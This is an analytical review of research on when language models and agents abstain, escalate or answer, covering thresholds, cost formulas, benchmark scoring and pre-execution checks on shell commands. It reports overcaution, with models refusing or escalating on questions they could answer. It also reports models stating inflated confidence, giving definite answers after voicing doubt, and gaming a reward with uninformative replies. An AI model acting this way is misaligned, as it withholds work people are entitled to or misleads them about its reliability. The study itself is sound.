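Some rules hold back answers because of a feature that has little to do with how hard the question is. Althoubi's command checker, which may reject a valid option because the help text leaves it out, is one example. Another is the gate in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification*. It scores each answer from 0 to 1 on three properties and averages them:

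- agreement between three sampled answers
- stability when the question is reworded
- overlap between the answer and the documents supplied with the question

The gate blocks an answer if one minus the average of its three scores is above 0.55. Without documents, the overlap score is zero, so the other two must add up to at least 1.35 out of 2. If the three samples all count as different, the agreement score is one third, so the total is at most 1.33 and the gate blocks the answer even if rewording changes nothing. A model could give the correct answer in all three samples and still be blocked because it phrased each one differently.

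In a test of 100 questions without documents, the gate blocked 98 to 100 answers, depending on the model. The test counted every answer that got through as a hallucination, even if it was true. Nobody measured how many of the blocked answers were right, so the result shows how strict the gate is, but not how many correct answers to easy questions it blocked. When two supplied documents contradicted each other, the same gate let through wrong answers on 7 of 10 questions for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, because the models had repeated one document consistently. The gate responds to how well an answer is supported, which is only loosely related to how hard the question is.

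The false abstentions on 10% of the answerable questions, mentioned earlier, came from an instruction rather than the gate. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had both the gate and an instruction to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. The instruction alone produced the same 10%, while the gate alone produced no false abstentions on these questions. There were only ten answerable questions, so the 10% is a single question. Both models answered it correctly without the instruction, so the instruction did lose an answer that they could get right. But the result is nearly useless for estimating how often this happens, because one in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from less than 1% to about 45%.

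In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a much larger sample and came closest to splitting false abstentions by difficulty. They gave three small commercial models 1,000 logic problems, each asking whether a conclusion was true or false given some premises. Every problem had a definite answer. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose it on 34.5% of the problems.

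Difficulty explained part of this. In one of the two problem sets, each problem has a known number of proof steps, from 1 to 20, and the models chose "Unknown" more often as the number rose. But even on problems with one to three steps, the rate could exceed 20%. GPT-5.4-nano also abstained far more often on a test where it was more accurate. It got 84% of one set of true-or-false problems right without the "Unknown" option and chose "Unknown" on 22% of them when it was available. On a multiple-choice logic exam, it got only 51% right but abstained on less than 6%.

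The word "Unknown" hardly mattered. When the researchers replaced it with "Cerulean", the models chose "Cerulean" almost as often as they had chosen "Unknown", and one model's response described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

Ling and colleagues then removed the "Unknown" option and reran the problems on which the models had abstained, and the models got about 66% right. The researchers conclude that the models could have answered most of these problems, which seems too strong, because guessing alone would get 50%. If a model either knows the answer or guesses at random, a score of 66% means it knew about a third of the answers and guessed the rest. The models' written reasoning suggests something similar. In 41% of the abstentions, the reasoning had reached the correct answer before the model chose "Unknown", and in 37% it had reached the wrong one.

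"Unknown" is also ambiguous here, because it is the correct answer to other items in both problem sets, where the premises don't settle the conclusion. A model that picks it may be making a logical error rather than abstaining. When Ling and colleagues asked the models why they had abstained, the models answered at least 94.6% of the time that the problem was unanswerable, which fits this reading. In a family of open models, the effect of training on "Unknown" answers was much weaker at larger sizes, so the 20% figure is probably too high for the strongest current systems.

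### Does training to refuse rare questions spread to common ones?

Yona and colleagues write, without giving a source, that tuning a model to refuse questions about obscure facts often makes it evasive about well-known ones. Several experiments are relevant to this claim, though they mostly test something slightly different.

To train a model to abstain, developers usually start by asking it a large set of questions. They then train it to give the correct answer to the questions it got right and to say "I don't know" to the ones it got wrong. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) reports that models trained this way also refuse many questions they used to answer correctly, and *GRAIT* (2025) describes the same problem.

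The earlier paper proposes two reasons why training could make a model refuse questions it can answer. First, the model may represent two questions in nearly the same way even though the training target is an answer for one and "I don't know" for the other. For example, a model may be able to say when one town was founded but not when its neighbour was, and training it to refuse the question about the neighbour pushes it towards refusing both. Second, the set of questions the model can answer changes during training. It may become able to answer a question whose target is still "I don't know", and so learn to refuse it.

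Both papers show that refusals spread from unknown questions to known ones. However, "known" here means that the model answered correctly beforehand, not that the fact is common, and a model may know some obscure facts and miss some common ones. An early version of the method also asked each question only once, so some of the "known" answers were probably lucky guesses. To test Yona and colleagues' claim, researchers would have to sort the questions by how common the facts are and compare refusals before and after training. The question set in *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan, Madhusudhan and colleagues, 2025) could be used for this because it covers both well-represented and under-represented subjects and marks which questions have an answer.

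Refusals don't have to spread, at least not to questions the model can answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares the two orders of training a model to refuse harmful requests and to refuse questions beyond its knowledge. Models trained to refuse harmful requests first gave substantially fewer correct answers to knowledge questions, while models trained in the opposite order learned both kinds of refusal and kept their accuracy. Developers can easily change the order.

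Refusal learned on one kind of prompt may also fail to carry over to another, even when the developer wants it to. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to respond "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they tested it without the instruction, it refused none of the unanswerable questions, because it had tied refusal to the instruction. Whether refusal carries over from rare facts to common ones probably depends on how similarly the model represents the two.

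### What comparisons between models leave open

*KGHaluBench* seems to offer evidence against the whole complaint. It asks models to describe randomly chosen people, companies, paintings and other entities, and first checks whether the description fits the right entity at all. It tested 25 models, each in ten rounds of 150 questions. The table shows six of the models; for the last four, the shares of all questions are calculated from the published rates.

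| Model | Declined | Described the right entity | Described it wrongly | Wrong, of descriptions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.2% | 38.8% | 30.0% | 43.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.5% | 38.8% | 58.7% | 60.2% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 55.9% | 22% | 22% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 49.7% | 46% | 4% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4% | 44% | 7% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.4% | 78% | 22% | 21.6% |

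If Llama and Gemma, the pair compared earlier, knew the same entities, then Llama's extra refusals replaced only errors, and it didn't miss any easy questions that Gemma got right.

But Llama may know more than Gemma. If it could have correctly described a quarter of the entities it declined, it would have reached about 47% without refusals, so by declining it lost about 17% of the correct descriptions it could have given. Both accounts fit the table, so the comparison shows that a cautious model can give as many correct answers as another, but not whether it withheld easy ones.

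The same limit applies to the three models that declined about half the questions or more. GPT-5 Mini made very few errors, but it described far fewer entities correctly than GPT-4.1 Mini, an older small model from the same company. If GPT-5 Mini could have matched the older model's 78%, its refusals removed about 40% of the correct descriptions it could have given. That would be a very large loss, and would surely include some easy entities. But the two models may have different amounts of knowledge. GPT-oss-20B declined even more often and was still wrong in half of its attempts, so its high refusal rate may reflect limited knowledge more than excessive caution.

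Pan and colleagues and Ling and colleagues rerun declined questions on the same model, which avoids comparing different models. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) instead tests eight models on two versions of 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. One version includes the correct answer, so abstaining is a false alarm. The other replaces it with another wrong answer, so abstaining is the only correct response. Each model gets each version three times. A third version without the option to abstain, repeated often enough to rule out lucky guesses, would show how many of the false alarms fall on questions that the model nearly always gets right.

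## Where should the threshold be, and do models put it there?

The right threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with a missing answer, or with taking a few minutes of a person's time. Two short formulas turn these comparisons into a threshold. Models seldom apply the formulas unaided, even when the prompt states how bad each outcome is, though training can bring models closer to the thresholds the formulas give.

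### From costs to a threshold

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) give a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ (lambda) is a penalty that the operator chooses. If an answer is right with probability *p*, giving it earns *p* − λ(1 − *p*) points on average. This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when

*p* > λ / (1 + λ)

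With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if its confidence is above 50%. The threshold rises to 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and the model should always answer.

In the example of one hundred refund requests, the agent is right on 65 of the 70 requests it is more sure about and would be right on 15 of the 30 doubtful ones. The table shows how many points each group would earn if the agent decided its requests.

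| Penalty λ | Threshold | Points from the 70 surer requests | Points from the 30 doubtful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | 50 | −30 |
| 9 | 90% | 20 | −120 |
| 19 | 95% | −30 | −270 |

At a penalty of 1, it makes no difference whether the agent decides the doubtful requests. At 3 or 9, it should hold them back and decide the rest. Above 13, the agent loses points by deciding even the surer group, so it should decide nothing.

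The formula applies to each answer's probability of being correct, not to the average over all answers. In the earlier example of ten groups of questions, a threshold of 50% left a quarter of the answers wrong rather than half, because most of the remaining answers were well above the threshold. An operator who starts from a target error rate is still weighing the harm of wrong answers against the good of right ones, perhaps without noticing. Cutting the error rate in that example to 5% meant withholding answers to questions that the model gets right 85% of the time, which is worthwhile only if one wrong answer does more harm than almost six right answers do good.

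DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive the matching rule for an agent that can pass a case to a person. Escalating always costs the person's labour, while acting costs, on average, (1 − *p*) times the cost of an error. The agent should therefore escalate when

*p* < 1 − (cost of escalating / cost of an error)

Suppose the clerk's six minutes cost $5 and a wrong refund decision costs $50. The ratio is 0.1, so the agent should escalate any request on which it is less than 90% likely to be right. Sending the 30 doubtful requests to the clerk costs $150, while the agent's errors on them would cost $750. On the 70 requests the agent is surer about, its five errors cost $250 and the clerk's time would cost $350, so the agent should decide those itself. If a wrong decision cost more than $70, the clerk should see all 100 requests.

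The two formulas are the same rule in different units. An abstention scores 1 point less than a right answer, and an error scores 1 + λ points less. The cost ratio is therefore 1 / (1 + λ), and subtracting it from 1 gives the threshold, λ / (1 + λ). The units are easy to mix up. An error that costs four times as much as an escalation implies a threshold of 75%, but a penalty of λ = 4 implies 80%.

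Both formulas assume the costs are known and fixed, and that each case is a single decision. The escalation rule also assumes the human reviewer is always right. If the reviewer sometimes makes mistakes, escalating is worthwhile in fewer cases. The cost of an error is particularly hard to estimate when an agent is in the middle of a long task, because a later step might catch the mistake or build on it.

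### What a biased confidence estimate does

The formulas require the true probability of being right, but an agent has only an estimate. If the estimate is always 10 points too high, an agent with the correct threshold of 90% will act when its true chance of being right is only 80%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias shifts the effective threshold by the same amount, and that the expected loss grows with the size of the bias in either direction.

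Suppose an agent's true chance of being right is spread evenly from 50% to 100% across 100 cases, and the costs are again $5 and $50.

| Bias in the estimate | Cases the agent decides | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | $450 |
| 10 points too high | 40 | $500 |
| 10 points too low | 0 | $500 |
| 30 points too high | 80 | $900 |
| 30 points too low | 0 | $500 |

Small biases toward overconfidence or underconfidence cause equal losses here, but large ones do not. An underconfident agent can at worst escalate every case, so its losses can't exceed the cost of reviewing them all. An overconfident agent's losses can exceed that limit because errors can cost far more than review.

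A constant bias doesn't change which answers score highest, so an operator who has measured it on past cases can cancel it by moving the threshold by the same amount. The operator can also skip the formula, try several thresholds on a sample of cases with known outcomes, and keep the one with the lowest total cost. That works as long as the new cases resemble the sample.

### Eight models with a choice between acting and escalating

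DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether models make this choice sensibly. They used four sets of recorded human decisions: whether guests kept or cancelled hotel bookings, whether a lender approved loans, whether crowd workers labelled Wikipedia comments toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the record. As a side test, they used a fifth set, about whom a self-driving car should save. The models that took it escalated 68% to 100% of the dilemmas, whether or not they had an accuracy figure.

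Each trial had two turns in one conversation. In the first, the AI model read a scenario, gave a one-sentence reason and made a prediction. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose to implement it or escalate to a human. In most trials the scenario included a clue from a simple statistical model, for example that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The clue indicated roughly how accurate the prediction would be, so the researchers could study how the AI model used an accuracy figure separately from how well it estimated its own accuracy.

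All eight models escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but their escalation rates started at very different levels. For each model, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to the escalation rates and took the accuracy at which the line crossed 50% as the model's implicit threshold. The last column of the table shows how many times worse than escalating an error would have to be for that threshold to be right, calculated with the escalation formula.

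| Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 times |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 times |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 times |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 times |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its predictions were certain to be right, which no cost ratio justifies. The other six thresholds aren't necessarily wrong, because the prompt in these trials stated no costs and each model had to choose a threshold without them. An operator who leaves the choice to the model gets that model's default threshold. Some of the curves also rose and fell irregularly, so a single threshold makes those models' behaviour look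 steadier than it was.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju conclude that model size does not predict the threshold, since GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini differ by 38 points and the two Qwen models differ by 25 in the opposite direction. Four pairs are limited evidence, and some differ in more than size (Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 are different generations). But the gaps are large enough that an operator who replaces a model with another from the same family should measure the escalation rate again.

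The researchers also removed the clue and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. If it escalated as often as it had when the clue implied 90% accuracy, they took 90% as its self-estimate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral, while actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. The method assumes that a model's own estimate affects escalation in the same way as a stated figure, which the experiment doesn't test.

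Mixtral was the most overconfident model on average and also one of the two most inclined to escalate. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with a self-estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 on toxic comments. An operator would therefore need a separate threshold correction for each kind of case.

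### Stating the costs and supplying the accuracy

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong answer carries four times the penalty of escalating, which puts the right threshold at 75%. They counted how often each model chose the option with the lower penalty.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
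| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Low scores are expected in the first and third rows, where the models weren't shown the cost ratio. In the second row, GPT-5-mini used the ratio to some extent even at its lowest reasoning setting, while Qwen hardly used it until it could reason at length. Reasoning alone did not help Qwen, because its predictions became more accurate but it also escalated less. Even with both the ratio and extra reasoning, Qwen made the higher-cost choice about one time in five and GPT-5-mini about one time in eight, although the prompt contained both numbers needed for the calculation. The runs with extra reasoning covered only 50 scenarios per condition, compared with 250 for the others, so their scores are less certain.

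Training worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to read the accuracy from the clue, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. The examples covered three of the four data sets and six cost ratios from 2 to 50. The trained model then made the choice with the lower expected cost 100% of the time on nearly every test, including those on film ratings, the data set left out of training. The one exception, at 98.3%, involved a borderline case in which both choices had the same expected cost.

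Without the clue, its score fell to about 84%. The model still followed the template and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the figure for its own accuracy, usually between 75% and 85% and usually too high. Even 84% overstates the model's ability. When an error is 50 times as bad as escalating, the threshold is 98%, so a model that invents any figure between 75% and 85% will escalate, which is nearly always right. When an error is only 4 times as bad, the threshold is 75%, which is within the range of plausible accuracies, and the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

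So the fine-tuned model learned the formula but not how to estimate *p*. An agent handling real refund requests seldom has a trustworthy accuracy figure for each one. If an operator had such figures, a line of code could compare them with the threshold without the language model. The hard part is still estimating *p* from the weak confidence signals discussed earlier.

### Do models heed announced penalties?

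Most models hardly react when the prompt includes a penalty for wrong answers but no accuracy figure. Mohamadi and colleagues gave three sets of questions to 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1. They told the models in the prompt that a right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, and asked them to maximise their expected score.

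No model abstained on any of 1,273 medical exam questions, whatever the penalty for wrong answers. The most accurate model got about 6% of them wrong. At a penalty of 25, that works out to an average score of about −0.56 per question, while answering "I don't know" every time would score 0. The models also almost never abstained on grade-school arithmetic.

The penalty increased abstention more on graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o abstained on 5% of them with no penalty and on 21% at a penalty of 100, while DeepSeek's chat model went from under 2% to 11%. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that models can detect their uncertainty more easily on harder questions. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is at least 99% confident. No model got more than 74% of these questions right without a penalty, so following that rule would have meant abstaining on far more than a fifth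 of them.

Failing to recognize the risk does not fully explain this. In one test with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 was given an ambiguous word problem about two people's salaries. It wrote that the missing information made the answer uncertain, mentioned the penalty, and drafted "I don't know" as the safest reply. It then gave a figure, which was wrong.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also asked models to state their confidence and compared each decision with the one that confidence implied. Neither confidence nor abstention changed much as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100. Abstention should have increased steeply, although confidence should have stayed the same because the chance of being right doesn't depend on the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the ten models made the decision implied by their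 own confidence between 12% and 62% of the time when the penalty was 10 or more. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then applied the formula themselves, using the models' stated confidence, rather than letting the models decide whether to answer. This raised the average score of each of the ten models. They conclude that models have useful information about their uncertainty but don't use it.

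That seems only half right for this test, because the models failed both to estimate *p* and to apply the rule, and software alone can fix only the second failure. None of the ten scores was above zero, the score a model would get for never answering. The stated confidence was also badly inflated. GPT-4.1-mini's confidence averaged 91%, with an average gap of 84 points between its confidence and its accuracy.

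In the escalation trials, stating the costs raised GPT-5-mini's share of lower-cost choices by 11 percentage points, even without extra reasoning. Wang and colleagues found no comparable effect when the same model answered exam questions. In the escalation trials, the model was given an accuracy figure and made its decision in a separate turn. This suggests that models can use a cost when they are given a probability to combine it with, but the tasks also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove it.

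### A reward for abstaining works better than a penalty

Some prompts do change how often models abstain. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that announce a reward for abstaining as well as a penalty for errors. Their standard prompt gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". With a penalty of λ for errors and a reward of *r* for abstaining, the threshold for answering is (λ + *r*) / (1 + λ), which is 70% here. After each abstention, the researchers made the model give its best guess, so they could count how many correct answers the abstentions withheld.

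They also tested extreme values on GPT-5-mini, using obscure factual questions. The table's second column is calculated from the formula, not taken from the paper.

| Points for right / wrong / abstaining | Threshold by the rule | Correct answers kept | Errors held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / −1 / 0.4 | 70% | 90% | 48% |
| 100 / −1 / 0.4 | 1.4% | 94% | 40% |
| 1 / −100 / 0.4 | 99.4% | 91% | 47% |
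| 1 / −1 / 40 | never answer | 68% | 78% |

Raising the penalty a hundredfold had no notable effect on GPT-5-mini's behaviour, which agrees with the other two studies. Raising the reward for abstaining moved its behaviour in the right direction, but much too little. With 40 points for every "I don't know", the model should never have answered, yet it still gave about two thirds of its correct answers. A model that applied the formula would treat a larger penalty and a larger reward as two ways of raising the same threshold. GPT-5-mini responded only to the reward, so it was reacting to how the prompt described the stakes rather than working out a threshold.

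The full *I-CALM* prompt also asks the model to state its confidence and gives it five general principles about truthfulness and responsibility. With this prompt, GPT-5-mini answered 56% of the questions and kept 81% of its correct answers. With a plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain, it kept only 47% of its correct answers, and a small Llama model answered just 0.2% of the questions.

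Zong and colleagues also compared their prompt with a simple threshold on stated confidence, set so that each model answered the same share of questions. The prompt was better for two of the three models, clearly so for the small Llama model, which kept 81% of its correct answers with the prompt and 64% with the threshold. For GPT-5-mini, the threshold was slightly better, keeping 82% of correct answers and withholding more errors. An operator can set the threshold to any value the confidence signal allows and see how the errors change, but has to find the effect of announced points by trial and error for each model.

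### Why grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame models' reluctance to abstain on the benchmark scoring described earlier, which gives an abstention the same score as an error. The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore zero, so even a wild guess is worth making.

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 multiple-choice questions with four options. The first abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on them, gets 10 right and 30 wrong, and scores 70. The second model ranks higher, although its extra 10 points come only from guessing. If each wrong answer subtracted 1 point, the first model would still score 60, while the second would score 40.

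Kalai and colleagues argue that adding one more test for hallucination does little to change this as long as the many tests that developers compete on still favour guessing. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, they propose "open-rubric" evaluations, whose instructions include the scoring rule for errors. For example, if a wrong answer loses 3 points and "I don't know" loses none, then by the formula the model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident.

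Tests should state the penalty for wrong answers because no single degree of caution is right for every use. If the penalty is hidden, a model's score depends partly on whether its usual rate of abstention happens to suit it. Stating the penalty also lets developers put the same questions to a model under several penalties and check whether it abstains more as the penalty grows. The tests by Mohamadi and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues do this, and the models did badly on them. Developers have had little reason to train for such tests, so these results don't count against the proposal. Artificial Analysis has partly adopted the approach with its net score, which amounts to a penalty of 1.

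People rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question, so a model could learn to follow stated penalties on tests and still guess when answering customers. Someone has to choose a default for these cases, and an open rubric doesn't determine what it should be.

Training often creates the same incentive, because developers often give reasoning models a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one or an abstention. *AbstentionBench* offers some evidence that this makes models less willing to abstain. Its roughly 35,000 prompts come from 20 data sets and include many that no one could answer as asked. In one, the user gives the dose per kilogram of a drug for a dog and asks how much to give, without stating the dog's weight. Since no definite answer to such a prompt can be reliable, a model should abstain or ask for the missing fact at almost any penalty for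 a wrong answer.

*AbstentionBench* compares two models trained for reasoning, s1 and the R1-trained Llama model mentioned earlier, with the ordinary models they came from. On average, the reasoning models abstained 24% less often when they should have, and the drop appeared even in mathematics and science, which reasoning training targets. They often made up the missing information, or expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite final answer, much as DeepSeek-V3 did with the salaries. Letting them reason for longer raised accuracy on ordinary reasoning tasks but generally made abstention worse.

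The Llama model was trained on R1's outputs, not with the 1-or-0 reward, so this comparison tests the grading argument only indirectly. *AbstentionBench* includes a closer test using Tülu 3, a family of open models with a saved copy from each stage of training. The stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers lowered abstention. Both results concern models from early 2025 or before, and, as noted earlier, OpenAI's o1 did no worse than an ordinary Llama model of similar accuracy. A carefully written system prompt also improved abstention, so the tendency to answer isn't fixed.

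### Training with a price on errors

If a reward of 1 or 0 trains a model to guess, the obvious remedy is to penalize wrong answers in the reward. Mohamadi and colleagues call this Reinforced Hesitation. During training, the model earns 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. They trained five copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on difficult competition mathematics, each with a different penalty. The last column of the table shows the accuracy of the copy trained without a penalty on the problems that each of the other copies mostly declined.

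| Penalty λ | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Unpenalised model's accuracy on the declined problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | – |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 34% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 41% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 55% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 75% |

With a penalty of 1 for errors, errors fall by almost half and the model loses less than one percentage point of right answers. The last increase, from 5 to 10, removes another 2.5 points of errors but also 19 points of right answers. That is still worthwhile if an error is ten times as bad as a right answer is good, because removing 2.5 points of errors is then worth 25 points of right answers.

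In each row, the unpenalised model's accuracy on the declined problems is below the threshold, so abstaining on them was the better choice on average. Some of the declined problems were easy, however. Mohamadi and colleagues describe a logic puzzle that the unpenalised model solved in every attempt and that the model trained with a penalty of 10 declined 72% of the time. In one of those attempts, it followed the same correct reasoning but stopped one step before the solution, with a comment about the time and complexity. They picked such puzzles as extreme examples, which show that training with a penalty can make a model decline easy problems but don't measure how often this happens.

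The loss of right answers was much larger on a task that depended on knowledge. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on medical multiple-choice questions. Without a penalty, it answered half of them correctly. That fell to 32% with a penalty of 1 and 6% with a penalty of 5, and with a penalty of 10 it abstained on almost everything. In mathematics, the model trained with a penalty of 5 kept more than nine tenths of its right answers. The medical model had few answers it could be 83% sure of, and at that penalty the rule is to abstain below 83%. The mathematics results came from a different, larger model, so the type of task may not explain the whole gap.

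Training the model to decide when to abstain also worked better than training it to state its confidence and then applying the formula. At a penalty of 10 on the mathematics problems, the two methods had nearly the same error rate, 2.8% and 2.6%, but the model trained to abstain answered 62.9% of the problems correctly, compared with 42.7% for the thresholded one. At a penalty of 1, the two were close. The researchers chose which version of each model to report by its score on these same problems, so all the figures may be slightly too good.

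Each penalty needs its own trained model, which is a drawback for operators. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model with the penalty stated in the prompt, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points between penalties of 0 and 10, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. This weak response, even in a model trained with stated penalties, is discouraging for the open-rubric proposal, although it was one attempt with a small model.

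*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward without an explicit penalty. Another model compares each response with documents from the web, and the response earns 0 if anything in it contradicts them and 1 otherwise. "I don't know" therefore earns 1. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B on obscure facts and graduate-level science, with the shares of right answers calculated from the published rates.

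| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts, before training | 20% | 71% | 8% |
| Obscure facts, after training | 18% | 27% | 55% |
| Science, before training | 49% | 50% | 1% |
| Science, after training | 44% | 28% | 28% |

On the obscure facts, training stopped 62% of the wrong answers and removed about 12% of the right ones. Stopping the same share of wrong answers with the simulated signal described earlier would remove about 32% of the right ones. When the researchers made the trained model answer every question, it was as accurate as before, so it had not forgotten the facts it declined to give. In written biographies, it made fewer than half as many claims, but the average number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. These are large gains for a small loss, but the model started with a very high error rate, and the first errors can usually be removed with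 the fewest correct answers lost.

This reward should, by its formula, have produced a model that never answers, because "I don't know" always earns 1 and an answer earns 1 only if it is right. The model keeps answering because the training also penalises it for moving too far from its original behaviour. When Chen and colleagues weakened that penalty, the model began to earn the reward by giving very short, uninformative replies. The strength of the penalty thus determines how cautious the model becomes. No one derived that strength from the harm done by an error or a missing answer, so an operator who adopts such a model has to measure its threshold.

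## What do checks on an agent's actions catch, and what do they block?

Automatic checks can stop most of an agent's invalid actions before they take effect, but their false alarms add up over the steps of a task. If a check wrongly flags 7% of correct steps, it interrupts about half of all ten-step runs in which the agent makes no mistake. The harm from these interruptions depends mainly on whether the agent can get past a flag by itself.

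### How actions differ from answers

A wrong answer usually does no harm until somebody relies on it, but a wrong action changes a file, an account or a database as soon as it runs. The agent's next steps then build on the result, and if the action failed silently, nothing prompts the agent to go back and correct it.

The tools an agent calls can also return wrong results without reporting an error. In *RSure-Agent*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,229 runs of agents that analyse satellite and aerial images. On the three benchmarks, 23% to 41% of the tasks that relied on tool results contained at least one such error. These errors reached the final answer in 82% to 93% of the affected tasks. In one task, an agent measuring the area of the small vehicles in an image got 507 square metres instead of roughly 33 because the tool that outlined the vehicles had included a swimming pool.

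A check can run before an action, when it can still prevent the damage, or afterwards, when it can see what actually happened.

### Three checks on shell commands

Althoubi tested checks that run before the action, using 9,930 shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) for 482 programs installed on a Linux computer. The 1,986 valid commands came from tldr, a collection of examples that people have written and edited. Althoubi then altered commands to make four groups of invalid ones, each also with 1,986 commands:

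- commands that name a program that doesn't exist
- commands that break the shell's grammar
- commands with an invalid long option (two dashes and a word)
- commands with an invalid short option (one dash and a letter)

The checker first has the shell's parser read the command without running it. It then checks whether the program is installed. Finally, it compares each option with a list extracted from the program's help text and manual. For about 9% of the programs the list is empty, and the checker lets their options pass. All of this takes a few milliseconds once the list exists.

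| Checks used | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Program name | 25.5% | 0% |
| Program name and grammar | 50.0% | 0% |
| Program name, grammar and long options | 73.5% | 2.3% |
| Program name, grammar and all options | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| The same, but skipping ambiguous options | 95.8% | 7.0% |

The first two checks are exact because they test directly for a missing program or a grammar error. All 198 false alarms came from the option check, which rejected real options that were missing from the extracted list. They were spread over 95 programs, with at most eight per program. A more complete list would remove these false alarms without making the checker less strict.

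About 30% of the false alarms involved a single dash followed by several letters, a form that can mean either one option or several short ones run together. When the checker abstained on these and let the commands through, false alarms fell from 10.0% to 7.0% and it caught just as many invalid commands. But none of the invalid commands in the test had this form, so abstaining on it couldn't reduce the number caught. An agent can invent an option of this form, and the checker would miss it.

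The 95.8% catch rate also partly reflects how Althoubi built the test. Althoubi used the shell's parser, a program lookup and a list of options taken from help texts and manuals to confirm that the altered commands were invalid. The paper presents these as independent of the checker, but the checker relies on the same tools and the same kind of list, so a high catch rate is expected. The false-alarm rate is more informative because people wrote the valid commands for ordinary use.

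It is unknown how many real agent mistakes the checker would catch, because Althoubi tried it on only 42 commands written by a Claude model, and all of them were valid. The checker also doesn't test whether a valid command is the right one, so a command that deletes the wrong folder passes all three checks if its program, grammar and options are valid.

### Blocking some commands and warning about others

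Althoubi proposes a gate that blocks only commands that fail one of the exact checks. If the option check finds a problem, the agent gets a warning and the command still runs. On the test set, the gate blocks half of the invalid commands and none of the valid ones, though 7% of the valid ones get a warning.

In practice, the checks can wrongly block actions despite the promise that they won't. The program lookup can miss user-defined shortcuts, and the parser rejects incomplete fragments that an agent may intend to finish later. Althoubi recommends abstaining in such cases.

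A larger limitation is that most of the commands the gate blocks would have failed with an error message anyway. The shell reports missing programs and syntax errors, and many programs reject unknown options, so the agent can try again. Checking first helps more with a script of several commands, because the early ones may change something before the shell reaches the faulty one. The shell test therefore shows that lightweight checks can find invalid commands, but it is weaker evidence that they prevent silent failures.

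### Edits that land in the wrong place

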